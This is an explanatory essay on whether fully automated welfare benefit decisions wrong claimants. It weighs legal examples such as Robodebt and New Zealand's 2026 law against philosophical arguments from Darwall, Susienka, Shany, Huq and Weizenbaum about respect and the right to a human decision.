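# Fully automated welfare decisions and respect for the people who receive them

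## How benefit decisions are made and what full automation removes

Welfare agencies pay money to people who meet conditions written in law, or fund care and services for them. For most of the history of the welfare state, officials decided who met the conditions. Governments increasingly use computer systems to do this. Full automation means that a system makes a decision with legal effect on a person and no official considers that person's case first. The system may grant a benefit, refuse it, reduce it or demand money back. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this treats the person affected with disrespect, and about why.

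New Zealand's parliament passed a law of this kind, under urgency, on 29 May 2026. According to 1News's *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), the law lets the country's welfare ministry approve an automated system to make "any decision" under the provisions it specifies. The Ministry of Social Development (2026) counts a decision as automated when no person is substantially involved in it, and it said its plans did not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, describes systems that range from fixed decision trees to large language models and predictive risk scores.

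Philip Alston's *Report of the Special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), written for the United Nations, gave an early and much harsher description of the trend. Drawing on some 60 submissions from 34 countries, Alston described a "digital welfare state" that uses data to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish", and warned of a slide into "digital welfare dystopia". Besides the loss of officials, Alston criticised the deep budget cuts, narrower eligibility and stronger sanctions that often accompanied digitisation. This combination makes it hard to tell which harms come from the software and which from the politics around it.

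### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman loses her job in a warehouse and claims income support. In an office with staff, an official takes the form, confirms who she is and notices a box she left blank. A good official may also notice that she qualifies for help with rent, which she did not ask for. Digital systems are used for some of these steps, including identity checks. India's Aadhaar scheme, which links a 12-digit number to a photograph, fingerprints and an iris scan, covers more than 1.2 billion people, and benefit recipients must use it. Alston points out that a lifetime of manual labour often leaves people with fingerprints that a machine cannot read. An official could instead look at the person's face and a document.

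The official then checks what the woman declared against payroll, tax or bank records, and calls her if the figures disagree. Her employer may have reported her last wage a month late, for example. A program makes the same comparison in a moment, but its instructions determine what happens after a mismatch. It may hold the claim, request a document, or treat the record as true.

Then the official applies the legal conditions. Some, such as age, residence or savings below a limit, can simply be looked up, but others require judgment, such as whether the claimant had good reason to leave her job or whether her flatmate is really her partner. Setting the amount is mostly arithmetic: a basic rate, plus additions for children or rent, minus a deduction for earnings.

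The agency then sends a notice with the result, the reasons and the way to challenge it. If the notice is unclear, staff at a counter can explain the reasons. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social security, reports that recipients received debt calculations as print-outs full of acronyms, because the software was designed for staff who entered data. Even tribunal members found the print-outs hard to follow.

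If the woman objects, another official in the agency reviews the facts and may replace the decision. After this internal review she can usually go to an independent tribunal, which in many systems decides the case afresh, and then to a court, which decides only whether the decision was lawful. Full automation can keep all these stages, but she first meets a person who can help her after the refusal, and only if she asks for a review. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) argue that by then the harm has happened, and that most people lack the knowledge or resources to seek review.

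Decisions about a claimant continue after her payments begin. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, as Alston describes it, jobseekers report their activities on a digital dashboard, and a missed obligation can suspend their payments with no human decision-maker involved. An adverse decision (a refusal, cut, suspension, cancellation or debt) can therefore come years after the claim.

### Calculating, recommending and deciding

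Software can take part in every one of these steps without deciding anything. It can calculate a figure from facts an official supplies, or recommend an outcome that an official accepts or rejects. It decides when the outcome takes effect without anyone reviewing it. This difference matters legally. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) to that year's disability legislation, an agency does not generally need authority from parliament for a program that only assists an official, for example by making calculations or recommending a result. That general rule does not extend to a program that takes the action itself.

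In practice, it can be hard to tell a recommendation from a decision. An official who takes part before a decision takes effect is usually called a human in the loop, and the power to replace the system's result with another is called an override. Without an override, the official can only approve the system's recommendation, which is then effectively the decision. Brennan and colleagues accordingly say that a human makes a process less automated only by having "real power over the outcome". That power varies widely in employment services. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep ultimate control when they use tools that classify jobseekers, while Australian caseworkers have little scope to depart from their tool's classification.

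### Rules and statistics

A rule-based system applies written conditions to recorded facts. For example, it might pay applicants who are residents and whose income is below the limit. Anyone with the rules and the record can work out the result by hand and name any condition the applicant failed.

A statistical system scores or classifies a person from patterns in past cases. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which estimates the risk of long-term unemployment, grew out of a method called logistic regression. In general form the method computes

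p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is a recorded characteristic of the jobseeker, each b is a weight that analysts fit to past cases, and p is the estimated probability of the outcome. Cut-off points then sort people into bands. A tool in Flanders uses machine learning on very large data sets instead, for greater accuracy.

The score describes people who resemble the applicant on paper. Two jobseekers with identical records get identical scores, even if one has a job offer that the record does not show. Such profiling is much more accurate than random allocation, *The Automated Welfare State* reports, but it still misclassifies some people, and some groups more often than others. One study of the Flemish tool found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk. How much an error matters depends on how the agency uses the label,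 since the same label can lead to voluntary training or a compulsory work programme.

The chapter uses a ranking of dangers from the scholar Henman, who considers the danger lowest when software recognises patterns, higher when it sorts people into categories, and highest when it predicts. The ranking is a rough guide at best, because Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out vast numbers of debt notices with very high error rates, used automated data-matching and made no predictions.

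### Discretion, with and without an official

Brennan and colleagues use two imaginary laws to show where automation becomes difficult. The first entitles every person listed as an Australian citizen in a particular database to a benefit. A clerk or a program can look up the name, and the program will generally be faster and at least as accurate. The second gives the benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Citizenship can still be looked up, but somebody has to judge the risk of poverty by weighing things like the rent, the debts, a sick child and a brother who sometimes helps out.

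The submission calls the poverty test discretionary, but "evaluative judgement" is a more exact term for a finding that requires weighing circumstances. Discretion is legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the individual case, as when an agency "may" waive a debt. An official who finds that the woman is at risk of poverty makes an evaluative judgement, but then has no freedom to refuse her. Both require attention to the particular case, so people tend to discuss them together.

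Brennan and colleagues argue that simple systems flatten individual characteristics and miss unusual cases, while more sophisticated AI relies on patterns and can rarely offer a nuanced assessment of one person's circumstances. The point about simple systems is more secure, because a fixed rule cannot take account of a circumstance that nobody wrote into it. The point about AI depends on its performance, which changes. A language model can at least read a letter explaining why someone missed an appointment, whereas a decision tree can only record that she missed it. An objection to automation based on poor judgement would weaken as that judgement improved.

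Legislatures can also remove judgement before decisions are automated. Australia's old invalid pension depended on whether the actual applicant had an 85 per cent incapacity for work. *The Automated Welfare State* recounts how a more abstract test replaced this in the 1990s. Applicants needed a minimum score on impairment tables, and officials considered whether people with that class of impairment could in theory do any job anywhere in the country. Together with related changes, this significantly cut the number of people who qualified. A claimant could deal with an official throughout and still get very little judgement of her own case. Human involvement therefore does not guarantee discretion, and an argument for keeping discretion does not by itself show what is wrong with a machine that applies a rule.

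### The case for efficiency

The simplest argument for automation is the volume of claims. Australia's National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability, processes over 660,000 payment claims a day, many of them already by computer. The Parliament of Australia memorandum states that the agency could not process them manually. At two minutes a claim, the work would take 22,000 hours a day, or the full working day of nearly 3,000 officials. The agency pays out over A$50 billion a year, so if that daily volume holds all year, the average claim is worth roughly A$200.

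These are mostly requests to pay for support that someone has delivered, closer to invoices than to applications for help. The figure is strong evidence for automating invoices, but much weaker evidence for automating decisions about who needs support and how much.

Governments present automation as a way to deliver benefits more efficiently. In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), New Zealand's social development minister, Louise Upston, cites the millions of decisions her ministry makes each year and says automation can deliver support consistently and "without undue drain on resources", with no change to who is eligible. Speed matters too, since a person without income cannot wait long for an answer. Australia's 2026 disability legislation gives the agency up to 90 days, rather than 21, to deal with requests to join the scheme, which officials still largely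 decide. Automation may also protect quality. *The Automated Welfare State* criticises Robodebt, but it credits early digitisation with considerable efficiency gains and with guarding against the worst errors while the Australian benefits agency lost experienced staff.

Automation does not guarantee savings. Alston reports that Ontario had spent $290 million on a new benefits system by late 2015, and that its auditor-general counted 1,132 errors in eligibility and payments, involving about $140 million. The system gave caseworkers more work, and some resorted to subterfuge to get fair results from it. Fast payment can also hide mistakes in the recipient's or provider's favour, and the number of claims processed per day is not evidence that an agency decided them correctly. The Australian National Audit Office found that the disability agency was reviewing only 0.4 per cent of claims by value,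 and that over half of what it reviewed broke the rules. The agency presumably selects claims it expects to be problematic, so this share should not be taken as the rate for all claims.

### What respect could mean here

Many people think that everyone deserves respect simply as a person, but also that some people deserve more respect than others. *Rethinking Respect*, by Lingle, explains how the philosopher Stephen Darwall reconciled these views in 1977 by distinguishing two attitudes. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone, especially of their character, and it rightly varies from person to person. Recognition respect is a disposition to give a fact its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to accept the limits it places on one's conduct. When the fact is that someone is a person, everyone is owed recognition respect equally. An official may therefore think poorly of how a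 man runs his life and still owe him a fair hearing.

In benefit decisions, recognition respect means treating a claimant as a person whose standing limits what the state may do to her, and to whom the state owes reasons. Alston argues that the digital welfare state tends to start from the assumption that the individual is an applicant and not a rights-holder, so she must convince the decision-maker that she is "deserving". This replaces recognition with appraisal, though human officials have done the same.

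Full automation raises the question of whether an agency can show recognition respect when no person in it has considered the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes the one who respects as typically a conscious, rational being, but adds that laws, systems and institutions can also express respect or disrespect. For example, laws against torture express respect for persons, and the institution of slavery was profoundly disrespectful whatever a particular slaveholder felt. On this view, a benefit system could be respectful through its rules, whoever or whatever applied them.

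Lingle's own theory makes that answer harder to accept. She argues that Darwall never explains why his two attitudes are both kinds of respect, and proposes that the basic kind is an inclination to take another person's perspective because one values it. On her view, respectful treatment derives from that attitude but can occur without it. Lingle is not writing about welfare, but her theory implies that a program could pay the woman from the warehouse on time, give her accurate reasons and honour all her rights without anyone trying to see her situation as she does. Much of the dispute is about whether the state owes her that effort or only the treatment.

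### Two questions and four answers

Much of the public argument does not distinguish whether the absence of a person is wrong in itself from whether it causes other wrongs. Alston's list of threats to dignity mixes the two. It includes electronic questionnaires that disadvantage vulnerable people, decisions that leave no room for questions, rules that ignore an urgent caring duty, slow responses to emergencies, and long queues. A better-designed system could fix most of these problems, and offices staffed by people have caused all of them. Only the last items on the list concern the absence of a person itself, and even there Alston's reason is the effect on recipients, some of whom need the care and compassion that a person can give.

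It is easier to test whether the absence of a person is a wrong in itself when the effects are held fixed. Suppose two people receive the same correct refusal on the same day, with the same clear reasons and a right of appeal to the same tribunal, but an official decided one case and a program decided the other. If the person refused by the program has a complaint that the other lacks, the absence of a person is a wrong in itself. If not, every legitimate complaint about automation is about its effects. The answer affects the remedy, because better software, letters and appeals could address complaints about effects, but only an official could address a complaint about absence.

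People take four main positions on these questions. Some hold that a state wrongs a person when it decides against her without any human considering her case, however accurate the result. Others object only when automation produces errors, leaves refusals unexplained or gives people no real chance to contest the decision. A third group argues that removing staff can treat recipients with more respect, because it spares them an official's prejudice and prying. The fourth position, which is close to that of Brennan and colleagues, is a compromise that would let machines grant benefits but require a person to refuse them.

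## The view that deciding without a person is disrespectful in itself

Suppose the woman from the warehouse has slightly more in savings than the law allows, and a program refuses her claim. Her record is accurate, the letter explains the limit, and she can appeal. People who think full automation is disrespectful in itself believe she still has a legitimate complaint, because nobody considered her case before the state turned her down. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

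1. Anyone who holds power over another person's basic needs owes that person recognition respect when using it.
2. Recognition requires a decision-maker who can understand what the decision means for this person and can answer for it.
3. An automated system can do neither.
4. A fully automated decision therefore withholds something the agency owes the claimant, even when the decision is correct.

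Philosophers, lawyers and a pioneer of computing have defended parts of this argument, but mostly with judges, doctors and therapists in mind. Applying it to a benefits office needs some further justification.

### Power over basic needs

A benefits claimant usually has only one agency to ask, whereas someone refused a loan can try another bank. The agency's decision may also determine whether the claimant can pay the rent. This dependence is the main reason to think the agency owes her more than ordinary good service.

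*Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) explains the German Federal Constitutional Court's "object formula", under which the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action. In a 1969 decision on a population survey, the court said that the state may not compulsorily catalogue a person's entire personality, as if taking an inventory. A related "subject formula" prohibits treatment that fundamentally calls into question a person's status as a subject by showing no respect for the value she has for her own sake.

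The word "mere" makes it harder to read these formulas as a ban on full automation. A program does process the woman's record and issue a result much as a machine sorts parcels, but any large bureaucracy treats people partly as objects of its procedures, even when staff carry them out. Orwat reports a test from the legal scholar Höfling, who asks whether compensating mechanisms still secure a person's status as a subject when she is in a position of dependency. Such mechanisms might include a chance to give her side before a refusal and reasons she can dispute, neither of which obviously needs a human decision-maker. The court's 2023 ruling on automated data analysis by the police, as Orwat describes it, also stressed safeguards, such as the ability to scrutinise algorithms and correct their errors. German law therefore supports the premise about power more clearly than the conclusion about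 machines.

Orwat objects partly that statistical systems generalise about people without examining the individual, but finds this ethically problematic whether a human or an algorithm does it. An official who denies a jobseeker a training place because people from her district tend to drop out makes the same mistake without using any software.

The premise about basic needs also seems too broad. When a government raises pensions by 3 per cent, software changes millions of payments without an official considering any pensioner's case, and nobody feels insulted. A defender might reply that the increase involves no decision about anyone in particular, because parliament chose the percentage and the program only multiplies. The same reasoning would apply to the refusal, because parliament also chose the savings limit and the program only compares it with a bank balance.

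A better reply is that the state owes people a justification when it turns them down, and that a pensioner who gets more money has no comparable claim to an explanation. This saves the argument but narrows it, because deciding without an official then wrongs people mainly when the decision goes against them. There may be exceptions, such as a finding that someone will never work again. It may bring her money, but she could still reasonably want to hear it from a person who has thought about her.

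### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends the premise about recognition in detail. She writes about high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as doctors do to patients, judges to defendants, and citizens to each other. She starts from Darwall's idea of recognition respect and adds that somebody has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing it as her own judgement about this person while aware of what it will do to that person's life. When an insurer denies someone coverage for a life-saving treatment, for instance, the patient deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes make the decision and tell her.

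Philosophers have long worried about "responsibility gaps", where a machine causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame. Susienka takes that problem seriously but describes a different gap, which exists even when the decision is right, because no particular person has taken up responsibility towards the person it affects. She says the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed with the machine. On this view, a judge who reads out a sentence that software chose has only reported an output, even if she would have chosen the same one herself.

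Her main reason is that recognition requires one person to see another as a moral equal in a vulnerable position. A court that sent every defendant to the same software would treat them all alike without giving any of them that recognition. She also objects that AI draws its conclusions from data about other people, when she believes she deserves a judgment about her own case.

This second reason partly applies to a score that places a jobseeker in a risk band. But Susienka goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since a doctor's prognosis also draws on how earlier patients fared. The reason doesn't apply to the savings limit, because the program checks only the woman's own bank balance. Susienka acknowledges in a footnote that her concerns apply mainly to generative and predictive AI, and not to classical systems that manipulate explicit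 symbols and rules. Many benefit systems are rule-based, but her central reason seems to apply to them anyway, because a decision tree cannot endorse a judgement either.

Susienka argues that handing over decisions also harms the people who hand them over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people thrive partly by taking effective responsibility for their society. Applying a law to a particular person also keeps open the question of whether the law is a good one. An official who has to refuse several people a week because of a badly drawn savings limit might start to complain about it, while a program would go on applying it. This is a good reason to keep officials involved, but it mostly concerns the officials and the law, since the people refused benefit only if the complaints eventually change the rule.

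Giving an official the power to override the software would not satisfy Susienka. She expects officials would rarely use it, and cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Even an official who signs every decision would be at some distance from the person it affects.

Her conclusion is still fairly moderate. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants the public to deliberate about which ones. (She lists the legal scholar Aziz Huq as an advocate of such a right, but he is one of its critics.) She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, so a state could sometimes have good reason to accept the real loss she describes. She also accepts that people who have experienced biased treatment may prefer a machine, and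 she would let them have one.

### From judges to caseworkers

Susienka does not discuss caseworkers, and her argument may not extend to them. A doctor treats a particular patient, often over years. A judge sees the defendant in person and usually has some freedom over the sentence. Some benefits staff are in a similar position. An employment adviser may see the same jobseeker every fortnight, and an official who assesses disability support has to form a view of how someone lives. Other staff take the next claim from a queue, check a few figures and never meet the claimant, so there is little relationship for automation to damage.

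However, one of Susienka's own examples is the denial of medical coverage, where the decision-maker may be an insurer's employee whom the patient has never met. If that employee owes the patient recognition, it is hard to see why a benefits official would not owe a claimant the same. Susienka expects the areas most in need of protection to be those that concern liberty, health and relationships. Sickness and disability benefits plausibly come under health. Income support fits less neatly, although a person who loses it may soon lose her home.

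It is also unclear where the duty comes from. If it belongs to the caseworker's role, a government could abolish the role, and then no caseworker would be neglecting anyone. It would be odd if a state could escape a duty of respect that way. Susienka could instead appeal to the duties that citizens owe each other, which officials fulfil on their behalf. But she warns that recognition fails when responsibility is so diffuse that nobody notices having it, and a duty shared among millions of citizens is very diffuse. Her argument is much more convincing where an official would have had to judge something about the person than where the official would only have checked a number.

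Critics can also point out that many officials give claimants no recognition. A clerk who refuses the woman's claim while thinking about lunch bears none of the decision's moral weight. Susienka holds that a life-changing decision should not leave the decision-maker cold, "and so much the worse for us if it does". On this view, the clerk is failing in a duty that a program does not have. The claimant can reproach him and may even get him to take her claim seriously.

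That is a real difference, but it does not give her recognition. If the state owes her actual recognition, it wrongs her as much when an indifferent clerk decides her case as when a program does. It would then need to employ officials and also give them the time and the inclination to think about each case. If it owes her only a chance of recognition, the value of a human decision depends on how likely recognition is, which varies from office to office.

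In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to the impact of such decisions themselves. This argument does not rely on the clerk's feelings. It is also meant to last longer than the common defence of human judgement, that humans catch errors machines miss, which they expect to "wear thin as technology evolves". They suggest, for "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone could one day be on trial before other jurors, and they argue that this awareness makes the verdict a form of self-rule.

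In the welfare case, a clerk, unlike a program, could lose his job, fall ill and have to claim benefits himself. This is true even if the clerk is indifferent to claimants, which gives the account an advantage over Susienka's. But a senior official with a secure pension and a paid-off house is unlikely ever to claim income support, and a citizen who decides on support for asylum seekers will not seek asylum in his own country. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed, and it is doubtful whether these officials meet that standard.

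Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that reversible roles are a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end could be to restrain people who would treat others harshly if they knew they would never be in the same position. Conventional benefits software has no interests of its own to restrain, and the legislators who set its rules may still have to live under them. If restraint is the purpose, reversible roles might be necessary for human officials but not for machines.

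A follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. This could matter when an agency has discretion, for example over whether to waive a debt that a sick man cannot repay. It makes no difference for the woman with too much in savings, because the law gives the clerk no power to show her mercy.

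### Whether a machine could understand and answer

The premise that software can neither understand a claimant nor answer for a decision might be true only of today's technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to base the case against machines on more than their current limits in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what users typed into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes the book as arguing that it is immoral to use computers for tasks that only humans should do. For Weizenbaum, these included tasks that involve respect, understanding and love between people.

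Weizenbaum did not think that computers would necessarily get such decisions wrong. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on ELIZA and its legacy, quotes his view that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach correct ones, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a critical review by one of the founders of AI, he repeats that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in some human affairs. For example, a program might accurately predict that grieving people miss appointments without ever having experienced grief.

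Weizenbaum also wrote that a person is dehumanised whenever others treat him as less than a whole person. He knew that human professionals do this. Surgeons who have spent years cutting and sewing may come to see their patients, and eventually everyone, as objects. Weizenbaum thought a surgeon needs some distance to operate but should still see the patient as a whole person. His basic objection to computer therapy was that it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. His wording is close to the German formula, but his objection is a prediction about what happens to patients, so evidence could count against it. The writer Pamela McCorduck replied that she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer.

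Benjamin Kuipers, a colleague at MIT's AI laboratory, made a more precise criticism in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people and make it unsuitable as a psychiatrist or judge, but he considered this a technical judgement, not a moral one. If a machine decides badly because it knows too little about human life, the objection is to its errors. To answer this criticism, Weizenbaum has to show that the basis of a decision matters even when the result is right.

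Answering for a decision is a separate problem from understanding it. *The Limits of Computation* also quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. To remedy this, Kuipers insisted that a human is responsible for anything a machine does, at least until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. A legislature can write this into law by treating a program's refusal as the decision of the department's head. Parliament can then question her, and claimants can take her to court. But she has never heard of the woman from the warehouse, so she is legally responsible for the refusal without having borne its weight in Susienka's sense.

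Perhaps a future AI could do both. Language models can already read a claimant's letter, ask about gaps in it and write reasons that address what the claimant said. Susienka replies that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotion, a human body and the shared vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She sees no reason to assume that newer AI agents will become capable of self-reflection and recognition. This is partly a forecast, and confident forecasts about the limits of AI have often been wrong.

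Susienka has another reply, which does not depend on forecasting. Even an AI that could bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another, so it would still be questionable for people to hand their responsibilities to it. This reply is harder to refute, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. A newly hired caseworker acquires duties to claimants by taking the job. She would have to explain why an AI that understood claimants, cared about them and accepted blame could not acquire duties in the same way.

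Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are more open to decisions by a future AI, since their objection would lapse if the AI could be in the position of the person it judges. For welfare decisions, that would require an AI that could itself be poor, not just one with better judgement.

### Two identical refusals

Suppose two women receive identical, correct refusals because their savings are slightly over the limit. An official spent five minutes on the first woman's claim and signed the refusal, while a program handled the other. What could the second woman complain about?

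The second woman might say that nobody checked her record, but the record was accurate. She might say that an official could have made an exception, but the law did not allow one. An official might also have noticed that she qualified for help with rent, but in this example the two women received the same treatment. These are good reasons to want an official in real life, where nobody knows in advance which records are wrong, and people who feel strongly that she has been wronged may be responding to them. Without them, her remaining complaint is that no one took responsibility for saying no to her.

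Condolence letters suggest that such a complaint can be reasonable. Suppose two widows receive the same kind words, one from a friend who wrote them and the other from a friend who had set up a program to send them. If the second widow found out, she could fairly feel that she had missed out on her friend's attention. But a condolence letter is meant to express that attention, while a refusal is meant to apply the law. When the law depends on a bank balance, a refusal is more like an invoice than a letter from a friend, and letting a program send it seems at most a slight wrong.

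The complaint is stronger when the decision requires evaluative judgement. Suppose instead that both women left their jobs because, they say, a supervisor bullied them, and the decision depends on whether they had good reason to leave. An official reads the first woman's account, believes her, and concludes that her reason does not meet the legal standard. A program reaches the same conclusion about the second woman. The decision is a judgement of what she did, so it is more natural for her to want it made by someone who could know what it is like to dread going to work.

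A "correct" refusal is also less clearly defined in this case, because reasonable officials could disagree about what counts as good reason. The law then leaves the choice to whoever has the authority to make it, and the second woman can ask why a program should have that authority. Making the program more accurate would not answer her, because there may be no single right answer among the reasonable ones.

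Someone might object that the respect both women received came from the rules. If laws and institutions can express respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, then a fair savings limit, clear reasons and an open appeal show respect for every claimant, whoever or whatever applies them. Susienka's own account of AI gives this objection some support, because she insists that people choose the data, the cut-offs and which errors to tolerate. Those people could have thought carefully about claimants, and some of them can answer for their choices.

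Susienka could reply that they were thinking about claimants in general, and that none of them considered this woman. That is true, but it shows only that something was missing, not that the state treated her as if she did not count. The state may well show more respect overall by using a program with humane rules than by having a conscientious official apply cruel ones.

Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, offers another explanation of what might be wrong with the automated refusal. In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, he observes that the power to decide someone's fate implies a hierarchy, so letting machines decide might suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above people. But software that decides benefits claims has no power of its own. A claimant who accepts an automated refusal is deferring to the ministry, just as a driver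 who stops at a red light is deferring to the authority that installed it. Some claimants may still feel humiliated, and that matters, but such feelings partly depend on what people are used to. Shany himself refers to a "present transitional phase" in which people still see dealing with humans as normal and dealing with AI as exceptional.

### Shany's proposed human right

Shany (2025) has also proposed a human right based on these concerns. His white paper for the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, sets out seven principles for an international AI bill of human rights, including a right to a human decision and to human-to-human interaction. Many of his reasons concern bad decisions, since AI may be unreliable, biased or opaque, and it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for it. Others would apply even to a flawless system.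 He argues that AI cannot feel compassion or authentically convey it, and that it reduces a unique person to a set of data. People may also find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority, with no meaningful part in decisions about their own lives.

Existing human rights law provides little support for this last group of reasons. It prohibits inhuman treatment, but Shany notes that nobody has so far understood this prohibition as a right to be treated by humans.

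Shany's proposal explicitly covers welfare. The right to a human decision would apply to decisions with significant implications, such as those about benefits eligibility, immigration status and health treatment, but not to the content of a social media feed. It would also apply to recommendations that people routinely follow, so an agency could not avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software suggested. The right to human interaction would cover sensitive encounters that can make people feel powerless, humiliated or anxious. Shany's examples include encounters between a judge and a defendant and between a welfare officer and a welfare recipient. Unlike Susienka, he extends the argument to caseworkers, and he does so because of how vulnerable the recipient is in the encounter.

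The right is weaker than it sounds, because Shany would accept effective human oversight, or an accessible appeal to a human who can meaningfully reconsider the decision. A program could therefore refuse the woman from the warehouse outright, as long as an official would properly review the refusal if she asked. If full automation is wrong in itself, that review comes too late. The state has already decided against her without anyone considering her case, and no one will consider it unless she appeals.

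Existing laws contain similar compromises. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it lets national legislation make exceptions. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), traces this right back to a French law of 1978 that banned sole reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct.

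The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision. Only excluding machines guarantees that a person considers every case. An opt-out might be enough if claimants can choose to give up recognition, as Susienka's allowance for people who prefer AI judges seems to imply, but it would help only those who knew about it in time.

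The same paper reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, among others, have endorsed a right to a human decision. Their endorsement is weak evidence that deciding without a person is wrong in itself, because lawmakers have also justified the right by citing arbitrariness, discrimination and a lack of accountability. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on all counts, including protecting individual dignity. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with different ways of involving people before, after and above the loop. In a benefits agency, this might mean that claimants help to write the rules, officials hear challenges, and supervisors can shut the system down. A claimant could have all these protections and still receive a refusal that no person had considered, which Susienka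 would count as a loss.

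## The view that automation is wrong only when it produces errors or denies a hearing

Other people think that a claimant with all those protections has no further grounds for complaint. On their view, the state owes her an accurate decision, reasons she can follow and a real chance to get mistakes corrected. It does not matter in itself whether an official or a program provides these things, so they see no difference between a correct refusal from an official and an identical one from a program. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the idea by saying that people should insist on better decisions, "whether by humans or by machines". Many automated systems and many offices staffed by people fail to meet this demanding standard.

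Defenders of this view disagree about how much to rely on the individual claimant. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, would mostly have the state test and repair the system. The legal scholar Danielle Citron wants that too, but would also strengthen the hearings where claimants challenge decisions.

### Huq's search for a justification

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks what such a right could mean. Because people design and train these systems, every automated decision already contains human judgement. Huq concludes that those who demand the right must want a person to act after the machine has classified the individual. He then considers and rejects four reasons why this timing should matter.

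Huq begins with accuracy. American courts generally understand a right to accuracy as a right to a procedure with an acceptable error rate, not to a correct result in every case. Huq reports that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. One study of defendants in domestic violence cases found that machine forecasts could cut the rate of repeat offending among those released from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If accuracy were all that mattered, a claimant might have a better case for demanding a decision by a machine than by a person.

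Huq next considers the claimant's interest in taking part. She might want to hear the reasons from a person, but officials can be as hard to understand as software, and another program may explain an algorithm better than a human reviewer. She might hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy. Without these reasons, Huq thinks, the demand for a person looks like "little more than an aesthetic preference". A more serious reason is that she might have information the machine lacks, and Huq spends much of his article on this.

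Huq rejects a third objection to automated decisions, that they lack reasons or fail to treat people as individuals. He argues that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. There are also reasons behind an automated decision, which people supplied when they designed the system. And a program can use evidence about the individual, just as an official can.

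Huq allows one exception, which is that statistical evidence is a poor basis for deterring people. He illustrates this with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who relies on that statistic will believe the screen is blue whatever it shows, whereas someone who looks at it will notice if it changes. Similarly, if an agency accuses a man of fraud because people like him often commit it, he will face the accusation whether or not he is honest, so the threat of accusation gives him no reason to be honest. Huq considers the exception minor because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. It may be larger in welfare, where agencies constantly make findings about the past, such as whether someone worked in March or lived with a partner.

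Finally, Huq considers whether human decisions benefit society by slowing down a state that would otherwise use its powers too freely and by leaving room for the law to develop. He accepts that these benefits may be real but doubts that an individual right would secure them. Scattered claimants, many under pressure from the same agency, are not well placed to police it. He expects audits and institutional changes to work better.

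### The claimant who knows something the machine does not

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until a conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human decision seems to be meant for exactly this kind of case.

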